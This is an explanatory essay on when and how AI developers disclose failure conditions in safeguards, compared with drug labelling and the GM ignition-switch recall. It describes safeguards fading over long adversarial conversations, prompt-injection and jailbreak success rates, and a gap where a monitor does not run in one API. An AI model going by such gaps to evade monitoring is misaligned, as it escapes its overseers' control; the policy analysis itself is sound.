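# Disclosing the conditions under which AI model safeguards fail

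## What a failure condition is and who might be told about it

Companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from causing harm. They include safety training of the model itself, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and action against the accounts of people who break the rules. A failure condition is a describable circumstance in which a safeguard works less well than usual or does not run at all. For example, a chatbot may point a suicidal user to a crisis line early in a conversation but fail to do so hundreds of messages later. A monitoring system may run in one product but not in another that uses the same model.

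Developers are well placed to learn about failure conditions first, since they run the tests and hold the usage records. There is no settled view on what they should then tell other people. Users and business customers could protect themselves if they knew, but describing a safeguard's weaknesses can also help someone get past it. Drug makers, car makers and software companies have dealt with versions of this problem for decades, through warning labels, defect reports and conventions for announcing security flaws. AI developers have had much less time, and laws in the European Union, California and New York now require them to disclose some information.

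### Safeguards and their weak points

Safety training changes the model itself. The developer rewards responses that decline or redirect dangerous requests, and the model acquires a tendency to respond that way. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's work with ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organisation, on how its model Claude should answer people who talk about self-harm. The trained tendency depends on everything in the model's input, including the earlier part of the conversation, so it does not work like a fixed rule.

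Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how far the tendency can fade. They took three models that anyone can download, from OpenAI, Meta and Google, and had a second copy of each play a user who kept pressing for either specialised medical advice or information about building weapons. A separate safety model labelled every reply safe or unsafe. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38–61% of sixth replies and 15–44% of 51st replies. The simulated user's messages tended to grow milder later in the conversation while the replies kept getting worse, so Salmani and Lewis suspect that once a model has partly complied, its earlier replies stay in the conversation and make further compliance more likely. The decline in safety probably carries over to commercial chatbots, but the percentages do not,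 because the study used only two requests, a relentless user, one automatic judge and fairly small models. OpenAI had acknowledged a weakness of this kind in ChatGPT a year earlier, in *Helping people when they need it most*.

A classifier is a separate model that reads a conversation and flags or blocks harmful content. It catches only what its makers built it to catch. In a post on the cybersecurity classifiers around Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists what they should block and what lies outside their scope, such as fraud that involves no malware. Anthropic also has to choose how wide a "safety margin" to give the classifiers, because a wider margin stops more dangerous requests but also more innocent ones.

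A filter can also fail because it reads too little of the conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested nine widely used chatbots with simulated users who had various vulnerabilities, and found that risk typically built up over several turns. A filter that checks one response at a time will mostly miss this kind of harm, because no single response contains it. OpenAI similarly says in *Our commitment to community safety* that a message can look harmless until someone reads it alongside the others.

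Monitoring follows behaviour over a longer stretch. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can work as an agent, using tools over many steps with little human input. A monitor checks the agent's written reasoning and its actions for things the user did not ask for. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor steps in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists places where the monitor is weaker. The monitor does not run on Astra in the Chat Completions API, one of the interfaces through which other companies' software calls the model. In the newer Responses API, it checks requests that arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, but it cannot join them into one history or automatically pause the conversation.

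Account enforcement means warnings, bans, tighter limits for risky users and, occasionally, a report to the police. It fails when the developer misjudges a case or a banned person comes back. Both happened before the attack at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), told the Canadian government in a letter that the company had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found a second account, which its system for spotting repeat offenders had missed.

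Developers stack these layers so that one catches what another lets through, so the failure rate of one layer is not that of the product. In its published tests of Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, OpenAI attacked the bare model with the classifiers switched off. Stacking does not stop every attack. The UK government reported in December 2025, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that its testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they had tried, though the time they needed to find a general method had grown from minutes to hours between model generations. One model can also carry different layers in different products, so the question of whether "the model" is safe in long conversations is hard to answer unless it names the product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude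 Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes the two as a single model with two levels of safeguards.

### What an average hides

Developers often give the strength of a safeguard as one percentage. Take an invented one: a safeguard holds in 99% of risky turns, where a turn is a user's message and the model's reply. If failures are independent of one another, like throws of a die, the chance of at least one failure in *n* risky turns is

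1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a safeguard works on 99% of risky turns and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over 10 risky turns and 63% over 100. The 99% figure can therefore be accurate even though the safeguard fails at some point in most conversations with 100 risky turns.

Now suppose that reliability also falls as a conversation gets longer, from 99% per turn for the first ten turns to 98% for the next forty and 95% for the last fifty (these numbers are also made up). The chance of at least one failure in 100 turns rises from 63% to 97%. A developer who tested only ten-turn conversations would still report 99% per turn.

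Independence is a doubtful assumption, however, and dropping it can also lower the share of conversations that contain a failure. If one conversation in a hundred goes wrong on every turn and the other ninety-nine never do, the average is again 99%, but only 1% of conversations contain a failure, however long they are. The dependence on history that Salmani and Lewis describe would produce some such clustering.

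Clustering also appears in real attack figures, which VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card for an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its uses, test results, limitations and safeguards.) The test measured prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. When the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 86% of the time. But the measured chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was only 78.6%, presumably because some of the test scenarios were much harder to break than others. With safeguards on, the figure for 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times.

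So a report of the average should also give the failure rate at different conversation lengths, the rate in different products, and the share of whole conversations in which something goes wrong. OpenAI uses more than one measure in the Astra system card. In one jailbreak test, the model gets credit only if it resists all *n* attempts. In the simulated mental-health conversations, the score is the share of individual messages that comply with policy, so a high score doesn't show how many conversations contained a message that violated policy.

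### Conditions, techniques, incidents and gaps

People who discuss these failures tend to confuse four things. Long conversations are a failure condition. A particular way of steering a long conversation so that the model stops refusing is a technique. If a person comes to harm after a chatbot encouraged them late in a long conversation, that is an incident. If the developer never connected the classifier to the product where the conversation took place, that is a gap in coverage.

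*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared system of reporting AI flaws, uses slightly different terms. A "flaw" is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, and an "incident" is a real event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Safety engineers call conditions that may lead to an incident a "hazard", while security professionals call them a "vulnerability". A failure condition is closest to a hazard, because it can exist for a long time before anyone gets hurt and doesn't require anyone to intend harm.

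The distinction matters most for techniques, because publishing a technique makes it more dangerous. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, in the post on Fable 5, rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A technique that is already public gets the full score on the last of these, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can score zero.

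A developer can often describe a condition without giving the technique. Salmani and Lewis published how safety fell with conversation length but withheld the prompts, the unsafe replies and the full conversations. However, a condition can itself suggest a technique. Anyone can make a conversation long on purpose, so telling the public that length weakens a safeguard gives an attacker a hint, though a weak one, since persistence is the first thing most people would try anyway.

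Gaps in coverage are an extreme kind of failure condition, but they deserve their own name because the developer can know exactly where they are. A developer can check its own systems to see whether a monitor runs in a given interface, while measuring how safety training fades over 100 turns takes experiments and leaves a margin of error. Uncertainty is therefore a much weaker excuse for not disclosing a coverage gap.

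Incidents, by contrast, attract attention because they have a date and a victim, but one incident does not establish which condition caused it or whether there was a general condition. A developer that reports only incidents will also not disclose a known weakness until it has harmed someone.

### Who can be told

Users cannot repair a safeguard, but they can respond to a warning by starting a new conversation, checking an answer elsewhere, or monitoring an agent they would otherwise have left running overnight. The person most at risk, such as someone in a crisis, may be the least able to act on the warning. Parents and friends may make better use of it.

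Deployers, the businesses that build a developer's model into their own products or work, can do much more. They can limit the length of conversations, add their own classifiers, or choose a different interface. A deployer that relies on OpenAI's monitor and has read about the Chat Completions gap knows not to run Astra there. In *API safeguards tools*, Anthropic also suggests that deployers store an identifier with each call to the model and consider assigning one to each user, so they can trace violations. But a deployer that doesn't know about a gap, and assumes the developer's filter is running, has little reason to add its own.

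Regulators and government testing bodies can compare companies, check a developer's claims and, where the law allows, demand a fix. They can also receive details that would be unwise to publish. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the bodies that test its models.

Other developers need to hear about a failure condition because some flaws affect many companies' models at once. Outside researchers need to know too, because they can check the finding, measure it better or work on a remedy. But Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that organisations do not by default pass on the reports they receive, so a researcher who finds a flaw common to five companies' models has to report it to each of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is one channel between developers,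 and in 2026 it announced plans to share information beyond its members.

The public includes journalists, courts, voters and people deciding which product to trust. The main documents available to them are system cards and risk reports, in which a developer periodically assesses the danger from its models and the strength of its protections. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months.

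These groups do not all have to get the same text. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of the Astra card as a public summary of a fuller internal report, which contains details that might help attackers. The UK institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* similarly recommends that developers write out the case that their safeguards are good enough, show it to relevant third parties for criticism, and possibly post a redacted version. But readers of the public version have to take the omissions on trust, unless the developer at least states what kind of information it left out and why.

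### Three questions for any notice

A notice about a failure condition, from a drug company as much as from an AI developer, can be judged by asking:

1. When did the developer know, and when did it speak?
2. How specific was it?
3. Could the notice have helped someone misuse the product?

It can be hard to say when a company learned of a failure condition. OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account in June 2025 but learned of the second only after the attack, and knowing about either account is different from knowing about a general failure to detect returning users. With a gradual weakness, such as safeguards fading over long conversations, there may be no single day on which the company learned of it. The fair test is probably when the company had enough evidence that a careful customer would have wanted to hear about it.

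A specific notice states the product, the circumstance, the safeguard and, if possible, how much less effective the safeguard becomes. "Safeguards may not always work" applies to every product and gives nobody a reason to act differently. OpenAI's notice about the Chat Completions API is a good example of a specific notice because it names the interface and the missing monitor, and explains that the monitor is missing because the interface does not let the model reason and use tools at the same time.

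The risk of misuse depends on how much a notice adds to what an attacker already knows or could find out in an afternoon, and it has to be weighed against what honest readers gain. The Chat Completions notice seems to add little, because the missing monitor exists mainly to catch the model doing things its user did not want, and OpenAI runs separate monitors against malicious users. A notice that a particular filter against weapons questions was off in a particular product would help attackers more if it were published while the filter was still off. In that case, the developer might reasonably fix the problem first, or tell only those who can fix it, before telling everyone.

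## Prescription drug labels and the boxed warning on antidepressants

A medicine that is safe for most people can be dangerous at a high dose, alongside another drug, or in patients of a certain age. Drug companies therefore have to disclose such conditions for almost everything they sell, and US rules specify how prominent each warning must be and how much evidence it needs. In 2004 the US regulator put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on antidepressants for young people. Researchers still disagree about whether the warning did more good than harm.

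### How a label ranks hazards

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a prescription drug together with its label, a long document intended mainly for doctors. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017), which collects the rules of US federal agencies, gives hazards four main places on the label. In order of appearance, they are:

1. Boxed warning. The FDA can require a box for serious dangers, particularly those that may lead to death or serious injury. The box has a heading in capitals, a brief explanation of the risk and a pointer to the details. The evidence should ordinarily come from patients, but serious harm to animals can suffice if no such data exist.
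2. Contraindications. These are situations in which a patient should not take the drug at all, because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. Only known hazards belong here, and a maker that knows of none must write "None".
3. Warnings and precautions. This section covers other significant dangers, how often they occur, and what a doctor should do to prevent or manage them.
4. Adverse reactions. This is the fuller list of unwanted effects, normally with the rate on the drug next to the rate on a placebo.

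The label must also state some of what the maker doesn't know. Where appropriate, the dosage section gives an upper limit beyond which nobody has established that the drug is safe and effective, and the pregnancy section must say so if there are no human data. An AI developer following this practice that had tested a safeguard only in ten-turn conversations would have to state that it had no results for longer ones.

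Each label opens with a summary called Highlights, which repeats the boxed warning in at most 20 lines. Highlights also lists changes to the most important sections, with the month and year of each, for at least a year. A doctor who knows the old label can see what is new without rereading all of it.

### How much evidence a warning needs

A drug maker must add a warning about a significant hazard "as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a causal association" with the drug, even if the link has not been proved. Proof can take years, and patients would be taking the drug without the warning in the meantime.

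An event belongs among the adverse reactions on a label only if there is some basis for believing that the drug caused it. In a rule on early label changes, the FDA (2008) likewise sought to clarify that a manufacturer may add a warning this way only with sufficient evidence of causation. Without these requirements, labels would fill up with coincidental events, and doctors would have trouble picking out the real dangers.

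A similar standard would suit AI safeguards fairly well. If someone dies after a long conversation with a chatbot, the conversation's length could be a coincidence. A controlled comparison in which the same safeguard repeatedly does worse in long conversations than in short ones would probably count as reasonable evidence, even if nobody could yet explain why. Salmani and Lewis's results come close to this for the three models they tested.

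### Reports within fifteen days and warnings without approval

A drug company must report some adverse events to the FDA long before it can draw conclusions from them. Under the eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the current federal rule, it has 15 calendar days to report any serious and unexpected event. "Serious" covers death, threats to life, hospital stays, lasting disability, birth defects and some other events that could lead to one of these. The company must report such an event even if it doubts that the drug caused it, and the report does not count as an admission that the drug did. It reports other events every quarter for the first three years after approval, and then once a year.

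The reporting deadline is counted from when the company receives the information. This partly avoids the difficulty of dating a gradual weakness, because a drug company doesn't have to decide when scattered cases became a pattern before it reports the first one.

An event is "unexpected" if the current label omits it or mentions it only vaguely. If the label mentions only hepatitis, for example, the death of liver tissue is still unexpected because it is more severe. A company therefore can't avoid urgent reports by putting a general phrase on the label. By this standard, a notice that "safeguards may not always work" would cover almost no specific failures.

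Most changes to a drug's label need the FDA's approval first. The eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application) makes an exception for a maker that adds or strengthens a warning based on newly acquired information. The maker can start using the new label as soon as the FDA receives the paperwork. It can't use this exception to weaken a warning or change the label's Highlights section. Any boxed warning must be summarized in the Highlights, so adding one requires the FDA's approval first.

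### Failure to warn

The power to strengthen a warning matters in failure-to-warn lawsuits, which claim that a maker knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell those exposed to it. Drug companies have argued that federal law overrides such claims when the FDA approved the label.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence in 2009. The patient, Levine, had sued the drug company Wyeth, arguing that the label for Phenergan should have warned more strongly about "IV push", or injecting the drug directly into a vein. A jury awarded damages, as FaegreBD's *Supreme Court Decides Wyeth v. Levine* recounts. The majority in *Wyeth v. Levine* held that Wyeth could have added a stronger warning on its own, and that there was no evidence the FDA would have rejected it. The manufacturer, rather than the FDA, is responsible for the label at all times.

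Ten years later, the Court considered a case in which the company had asked to change its label. When the FDA approved Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax in 1995, the label did not mention a risk of unusual thigh-bone fractures, which was then speculative. Merck applied in 2008 to add such fractures to the adverse reactions section, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019). Merck added a warning only in 2011, on the FDA's orders. Patients with fractures sued, and Merck replied that the FDA would have rejected any earlier attempt to add one, according to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019).

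The Court ruled 9–0 that this defence requires "clear evidence" that the maker fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told the maker it would not approve the warning. SCOTUSblog's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* adds that a judge, rather than a jury, normally decides whether the evidence meets this test. A maker that withholds its evidence from the FDA can't use this defence later, and the law firm Morgan Lewis concluded that makers now have more reason to tell the FDA about new risks early.

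AI developers would find that excuse even harder to use. No US agency has to approve a system card, so a developer can add a warning whenever it likes. It is less clear how far failure-to-warn liability applies to chatbots, which is one of the issues in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

### The trials behind the antidepressant warning

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, doctors prescribed newer antidepressants, many of them selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), to a fast-growing number of children and teenagers. Several published trials described the drugs as safe and effective for young people. But *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) recounts that many other trials had gone unpublished, probably because the drugs had not worked. Some of the data also pointed to more suicidal thoughts and behaviour. In May 2003 the UK regulator advised against giving one SSRI, paroxetine,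 to depressed patients under 18, and the FDA issued advisories later that year.

In *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, Dawson and Pies (2026) summarise the analysis behind the boxed warning. The analysis pooled 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients. The trials had recorded suicidal events inconsistently, so the FDA commissioned experts at Columbia University to reclassify the events without knowing who had taken the drug. About 4% of patients on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo, or roughly one extra case for every 50 patients treated. Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

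Spielmans and colleagues report that the odds of a suicidal event were 71% higher on the drug across 23 trials (odds ratio 1.71, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.77). The data are consistent with anything from a 14% increase in the odds to nearly a tripling.

The FDA issued the boxed warning in October 2004, about 17 months after the UK's advice on paroxetine. It later extended the warning to young adults. For that decision, its advisers reviewed 295 trials with 77,000 adults and found five extra cases of suicidal thoughts or behaviour per thousand patients aged 18 to 24, according to Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants*.

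The warning specifies the age groups, the outcome, the comparison with placebo and the short length of the studies. Families and doctors can also act on it. Kaiser Permanente's *FDA Advisories for Antidepressants*, a page for patients, explains that families should watch closely for warning signs and that doctors should weigh the risk against the need for treatment.

The number of suicidal events depended a good deal on who counted them. In a paroxetine trial known as Study 329, the original article reported five among 93 patients on the drug, mostly under the label "emotional lability". The FDA's review found eight, and independent researchers who later got access to the original case reports found ten.

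The choice of measure also affected whether the risk appeared. When reviewers went through the event reports from paroxetine's trials in young people, they found suicidal events in 3.4% of patients on the drug and 0.9% on placebo. But the suicide questions on the depression rating scales showed no difference. A company that looked only at the rating scales could have reported in good faith that there was no problem. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides whether to count bad messages or conversations with at least one bad message.

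Critics of the warning make two good points about the trials. Most trials excluded actively suicidal patients, so the participants don't represent the people doctors treat. And as Dawson and Pies object, the pooled figure combines mild suicidal thoughts with attempts, although thoughts poorly predict who will die by suicide. Spielmans and colleagues reply that suicidal thoughts do predict later attempts among adolescents, and that the absence of deaths is less reassuring because the patients were low-risk and saw doctors often.

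The higher rate also appeared in the largest adolescent depression trial funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health. In its first 12 weeks, 9.2% of adolescents on fluoxetine alone had a suicidal event, compared with 2.7% on placebo. The evidence therefore easily met the standard for a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, but it did not show that antidepressants cause more suicides among young people than they prevent.

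### What happened after the warning

The FDA wanted doctors to monitor young patients more closely. But a warning can also scare people away from treatment, and because depression is a major risk factor for suicide, even a true warning could leave patients worse off.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, found that after the warnings and heavy media coverage, antidepressant use fell and suicide attempts among young people rose, although completed suicides did not change. Soumerai, Koppel, Naci and colleagues (2024), in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, reviewed 34 studies and kept the 11 that met their design standards. Several of these found that mental health care declined after the warnings, followed by marked increases in psychiatric drug poisonings and suicide deaths. Patient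 Care Online (2024) reported that Soumerai, who also co-wrote the 2014 study, called on the FDA to move the boxed warning into the routine warnings or possibly remove it. An article in the magazine Regulation (2026) similarly argues that the FDA's decision appears to have increased youth suicide.

The 2014 study by Lu and colleagues did not count suicide attempts directly. It used poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a stand-in, and Barber and Miller, two researchers who had helped validate that measure, objected in a published response. The measure caught only 40% of real attempts, and about a third of the American poisonings it counted were not attempts. It could still reveal a real trend if its errors stayed constant, but the response also listed five other data sources, none of which showed a rise in attempts or suicides at the time. The 2024 review used the same stand-in for attempts,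 so the objection applies to that part of it as well, though not to its finding on deaths.

Spielmans and colleagues also point out that antidepressant use in the 2014 study changed by less than one percentage point, a small change to explain a large effect. They are equally critical of an influential 2007 paper by Gibbons and colleagues, which connected the warnings to a 14% rise in US youth suicides between 2003 and 2004. The boxed warning arrived only in October 2004, although the FDA had issued its first advisories a year earlier. Gibbons and colleagues expected suicides among children to keep rising in 2005, but there was no substantial increase.

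Other changes in those years may also have affected suicide rates. In a Swedish study of data from 1990 to 2000, suicides fell as antidepressant sales rose, but the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for unemployment and alcohol sales. Among people up to 25, higher sales were associated with more suicides.

Newspaper coverage may have contributed as much as labels to the fall in prescribing. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that changes in SSRI use in the Netherlands and the UK coincided with intense media coverage and were temporary. Use doubled over the whole decade. The paper does not call the link between coverage and use causal.

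Goodman and Storch (2020), in a commentary on *Duty to Warn*, praised its critique of the backlash studies but noted that its own conclusions also relied mostly on correlational data. Goodman had chaired the FDA committee whose hearings led to the boxed warning. The evidence for the risk is stronger than the evidence that the warning backfired, because it comes from trials that randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, and no randomized trial tested the warning. The 2024 review is still a reason for concern, because no one has shown that the warning helped either.

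The warning was meant to make doctors monitor patients more closely, but Soumerai and colleagues found only one study of whether they did. It showed no increase in monitoring, and the researchers urged caution in drawing conclusions from so little evidence, HMP Global Learning Network reported. An AI developer could collect much better evidence on the effects of its warnings. If it warned users that a safeguard weakens in long conversations, its usage records would show within weeks whether people started new conversations more often, ignored the notice or stopped using the product.

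The UK has moved in the opposite direction from Soumerai's recommendation. In October 2026 its medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced a boxed warning for antidepressant patient leaflets and said it expected a warning card in or on the packs. The aim was to make existing warnings clearer and easier to find, "not to discourage use". *Pharmacies could stock antidepressant suicidal behaviour warnings* (Marshall, 2026) reports that an expert commission had advised on the wording in late 2025, so even changing how a known risk is presented took most of a year.

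### Labels of this kind for AI

In 2024 Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University proposed "responsible use" labels for AI in health care, modelled on the FDA's. Ghassemi explained the idea in MIT News' *3 Questions*. A label would list approved uses, the "ingredients" (such as the training data), completed studies, possible side effects and warnings. Above all, it should state when, where and how a model is meant to work. A model trained on hospital records from before the Covid-19 pandemic may do badly on later ones, and a model often performs worse when it is used at a hospital in a different place.

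Ghassemi recognised that this is harder with generative models, which have many uses. Time and place are less informative for these models, so the label has to be more explicit about approved and unapproved uses. Suppose a developer has tested a model for turning doctors' notes into billing codes and found that it overbills for certain conditions. The label should disclose the overbilling and discourage hospitals from using the model to decide who sees a specialist, which the developer hasn't tested it for.

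Developers and deployers would write the first version of the label. Someone else should check the claims before anyone uses the model, and in health care that could be a federal agency. Ghassemi also expects developers to take more care if they know they will have to disclose their choices. Few would want to admit, for example, that they had trained a model only on conversations with men.

The proposal was for health care, but the structure of a drug label could also work for a general-purpose model. Its sections might contain the following:

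| Section of a drug label | Possible content for a general-purpose model |
|---|---|
| Boxed warning | A condition in which a safeguard against severe harm becomes much weaker, such as replies to suicidal users late in long conversations |
| Contraindications | Uses to avoid altogether, such as leaving an agent unattended in an interface where no monitor runs |
| Warnings and precautions | Other failure conditions, with the size of the decline and what a user or deployer can do about it |
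| Adverse reactions | Failure rates by product and conversation length, next to the rate in ordinary use |
| Recent major changes | A dated list of changes to the model and its safeguards |

Most of this would take one or two pages. A system card can contain the same facts, but a deployer may have to search a long document for the one that affects its product.

### Where the comparison breaks down

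A drugmaker generally needs the FDA's approval before it changes a drug's formula, so the tablets a patient takes today are essentially the ones that doctors tested in the trials. But an AI developer can change a model or a classifier at any time, and a failure rate measured in March may be wrong by June. A label for a model would need a version and a date, and the developer would have to repeat the tests after every substantial change. This is feasible because automated tests with simulated users take hours or days, while a clinical trial can take years.

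Doctors also interpret the drug label for patients. They can understand a technical document, and they know something about the person they are treating. Deployers can do the same for some AI products, and a hospital that buys a model should have staff who read the label. Someone who opens a chatbot at home has nobody to do this for them. Regulators don't rely on doctors alone to inform patients about antidepressants, so US pharmacies hand out a medication guide and the UK wants a card in the box. The nearest equivalent for AI is a short notice inside the chatbot, but such disclaimers have their own problems.

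The trials let the FDA compare the rate of harm in people who took the drug with the rate in similar people who didn't. AI developers can easily run part of this experiment by comparing a safeguard in short and long conversations thousands of times, without putting anyone at risk. But these tests measure only how often the safeguard fails, and nobody knows how many of those failures would have led to an injury or a death.

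Usage records can't easily establish the rate of harm. Dawson and Pies describe a problem called confounding by indication, in which patients on antidepressants may have a higher suicide rate because they were more ill to begin with. Similarly, people in distress may have longer conversations with chatbots, and long conversations would then precede more suicides even if length had no effect on the safeguards. For now, an AI label would have to give failure rates from tests and state that the rate of harm is unknown. It could still meet the "reasonable evidence" standard, which does not require a known rate.

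The largest difference is that reading a drug's label can't make the drug more dangerous to other patients. A few readers may misuse what a label says about overdoses and abuse, but a warning about hepatitis doesn't make the drug more likely to cause it. But a notice that a filter is off in one product can increase the number of harmful requests that get through. The drug rules don't address this problem because they are based on the assumption that the danger stays the same however many people know about it. That assumption is reasonable for a safeguard that weakens when a distressed person talks to a chatbot for hours, because that person isn't trying to defeat it. It doesn't hold for safeguards meant to stop deliberate misuse, since people can use the disclosure to get around them.

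## The General Motors ignition switch and the duty to report a known defect

A US car company must report a safety defect within five working days, but that period starts only once someone has determined that the defect exists, whereas a drug company's 15 days start when it receives a report of serious harm. General Motors (GM) took more than a decade to determine that an ignition switch was a safety defect, though it could slip out of position in a moving car, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags.

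### Five working days from a determination

The federal regulation *49 C.F.R. Part 573* requires a vehicle maker to report a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days after the defect "has been determined to be safety related". Either the maker or the head of NHTSA can make that determination. The first report can be incomplete, as long as it contains a few basic facts. The maker must also notify dealers and owners and offer a remedy, normally free of charge. People usually call this procedure a recall.

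In 1971 the truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days instead of five to report a defect, according to a letter from NHTSA. But when the deadline starts matters more than how long it is. At GM, a suspected defect went from an investigations group to a weekly review meeting and then through further committees. Only the last committee, made up of three vice presidents, could declare a safety defect.

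### A switch below specification

GM later admitted to a statement of facts, which prosecutors attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. In March 2001 GM specified that turning the switch from "Run" to "Accessory" should take at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque, or turning force. Early versions repeatedly failed the supplier's tests. The supplier warned that a stronger switch could mean delays and higher costs. The GM engineer in charge, who was "tired of the switch from hell", told the supplier to carry on.

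The Saturn Ion went on sale with the switch in 2002, and the Chevrolet Cobalt followed in 2004. McSwain Engineering (2014) measured a torque of 9.24 newton-centimetres in a Cobalt switch from the 2005 model year, about 60% of the specification. A bump from the driver's knee could turn the car off. The driver would then lose power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not deploy in a crash.

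### Years as an inconvenience

Customers, journalists and GM's test drivers soon reported stalls. In November 2004 GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries, and closed it four months later because no fix offered "an acceptable business case". The fixes it rejected included a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar per car.

Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate the delay, explained the focus on cost in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014). The engineers did not realise that the airbags would fail when the key turned, so they saw no safety issue. The Cobalt's performance manager disagreed at the time, because a sudden loss of power steering and brakes seemed dangerous in itself.

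GM did issue a limited warning in February 2005, when it sent dealers a notice about a possible "stall" (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). It told dealers to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings, but did not write to the customers themselves. In June, GM acknowledged the problem in a press statement and told a newspaper that it did not consider the problem a safety issue.

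Later that year, GM sent dealers a more formal bulletin that left out the word "stall". A senior manager had ordered the omission to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. Customers would naturally describe the problem as stalling, so a dealer who searched for that word would not find the bulletin. It offered a key insert to customers who complained, and only about 430 received one between 2005 and 2014.

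The classification had some basis at first, because NHTSA itself agreed that stalls were not necessarily safety defects. But the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* points out that stalling had been the subject of more than 300 safety recalls, and that GM had lost a court case over loss of power on the road. In March 2010, GM recalled Cobalts over an unrelated steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect in itself, which by the same standard made the ignition switch a safety defect too.

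### A redesign with the old part number

In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one for new cars. Contrary to GM's normal practice, the new switch kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the two apart without opening them. Investigators later struggled to explain why airbag failures clustered in cars from before the change. Other engineers knew about the new switch, and an entry about it appeared in one inquiry's log in March 2007, but the people investigating the airbags did not find out until 2013.

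People outside GM connected the switch with the airbags much earlier. Two teenagers died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006. Within months, a police officer and a team at Indiana University separately concluded that the switch's position had stopped the airbags from deploying. The university's report cited GM's bulletin. NHTSA asked GM about airbag failures the following spring, and GM entered the issue into the first stage of its recall process, but GM's investigators did not follow up.

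In the spring of 2012, GM engineers visited a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault. One noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned, so the group got fish-weighing scales from a bait shop to measure the force. In May they returned with better equipment and confirmed that in most of the cars from model years 2003 to 2007, the key turned with less force than the specification required.

GM still kept the matter outside its formal recall process for more than 17 months. Staff wanted an affordable repair, enough parts, and a complete explanation of why later cars were unaffected. That explanation came from a lawsuit over a death in Georgia. In April 2013 the family's lawyer confronted the engineer with X-rays of the two switches. In October GM received documents confirming the change, and in November it started the formal process. The recall decision took another 87 days, although GM had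 told NHTSA in the week the process started that its decisions took an average of 13 days from that stage.

GM decided to issue a recall on 31 January 2014 and informed NHTSA on 7 February. The recall initially covered 619,122 cars, but by the end of March the US total had reached 2,190,934.

### Deaths and penalties

GM acknowledged 15 deaths, counting only crashes in which the switch may have helped keep the frontal airbags from deploying. That definition seems to exclude the Georgia case, in which the family blamed the loss of power steering. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) later reported 124 confirmed deaths and 275 serious injuries.

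In NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM admitted that it had missed the five-day deadline and agreed to pay $35 million, the legal maximum for a related series of violations. It was the largest civil penalty from an NHTSA recall investigation at the time, but it came to only about $16 per recalled car.

In 2015 prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from NHTSA and with wire fraud. The fraud charge concerned used cars that GM had certified as safe. Dealers sold about 800 of these cars with the faulty switch. GM forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor, and the government deferred the prosecution for three years. Bloomberg (2015) reported that prosecutors charged no individuals. Prosecutors had to rely on general laws against fraud and concealment because Congress has set no criminal penalty for missing the five-day deadline.

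### When a company "knows"

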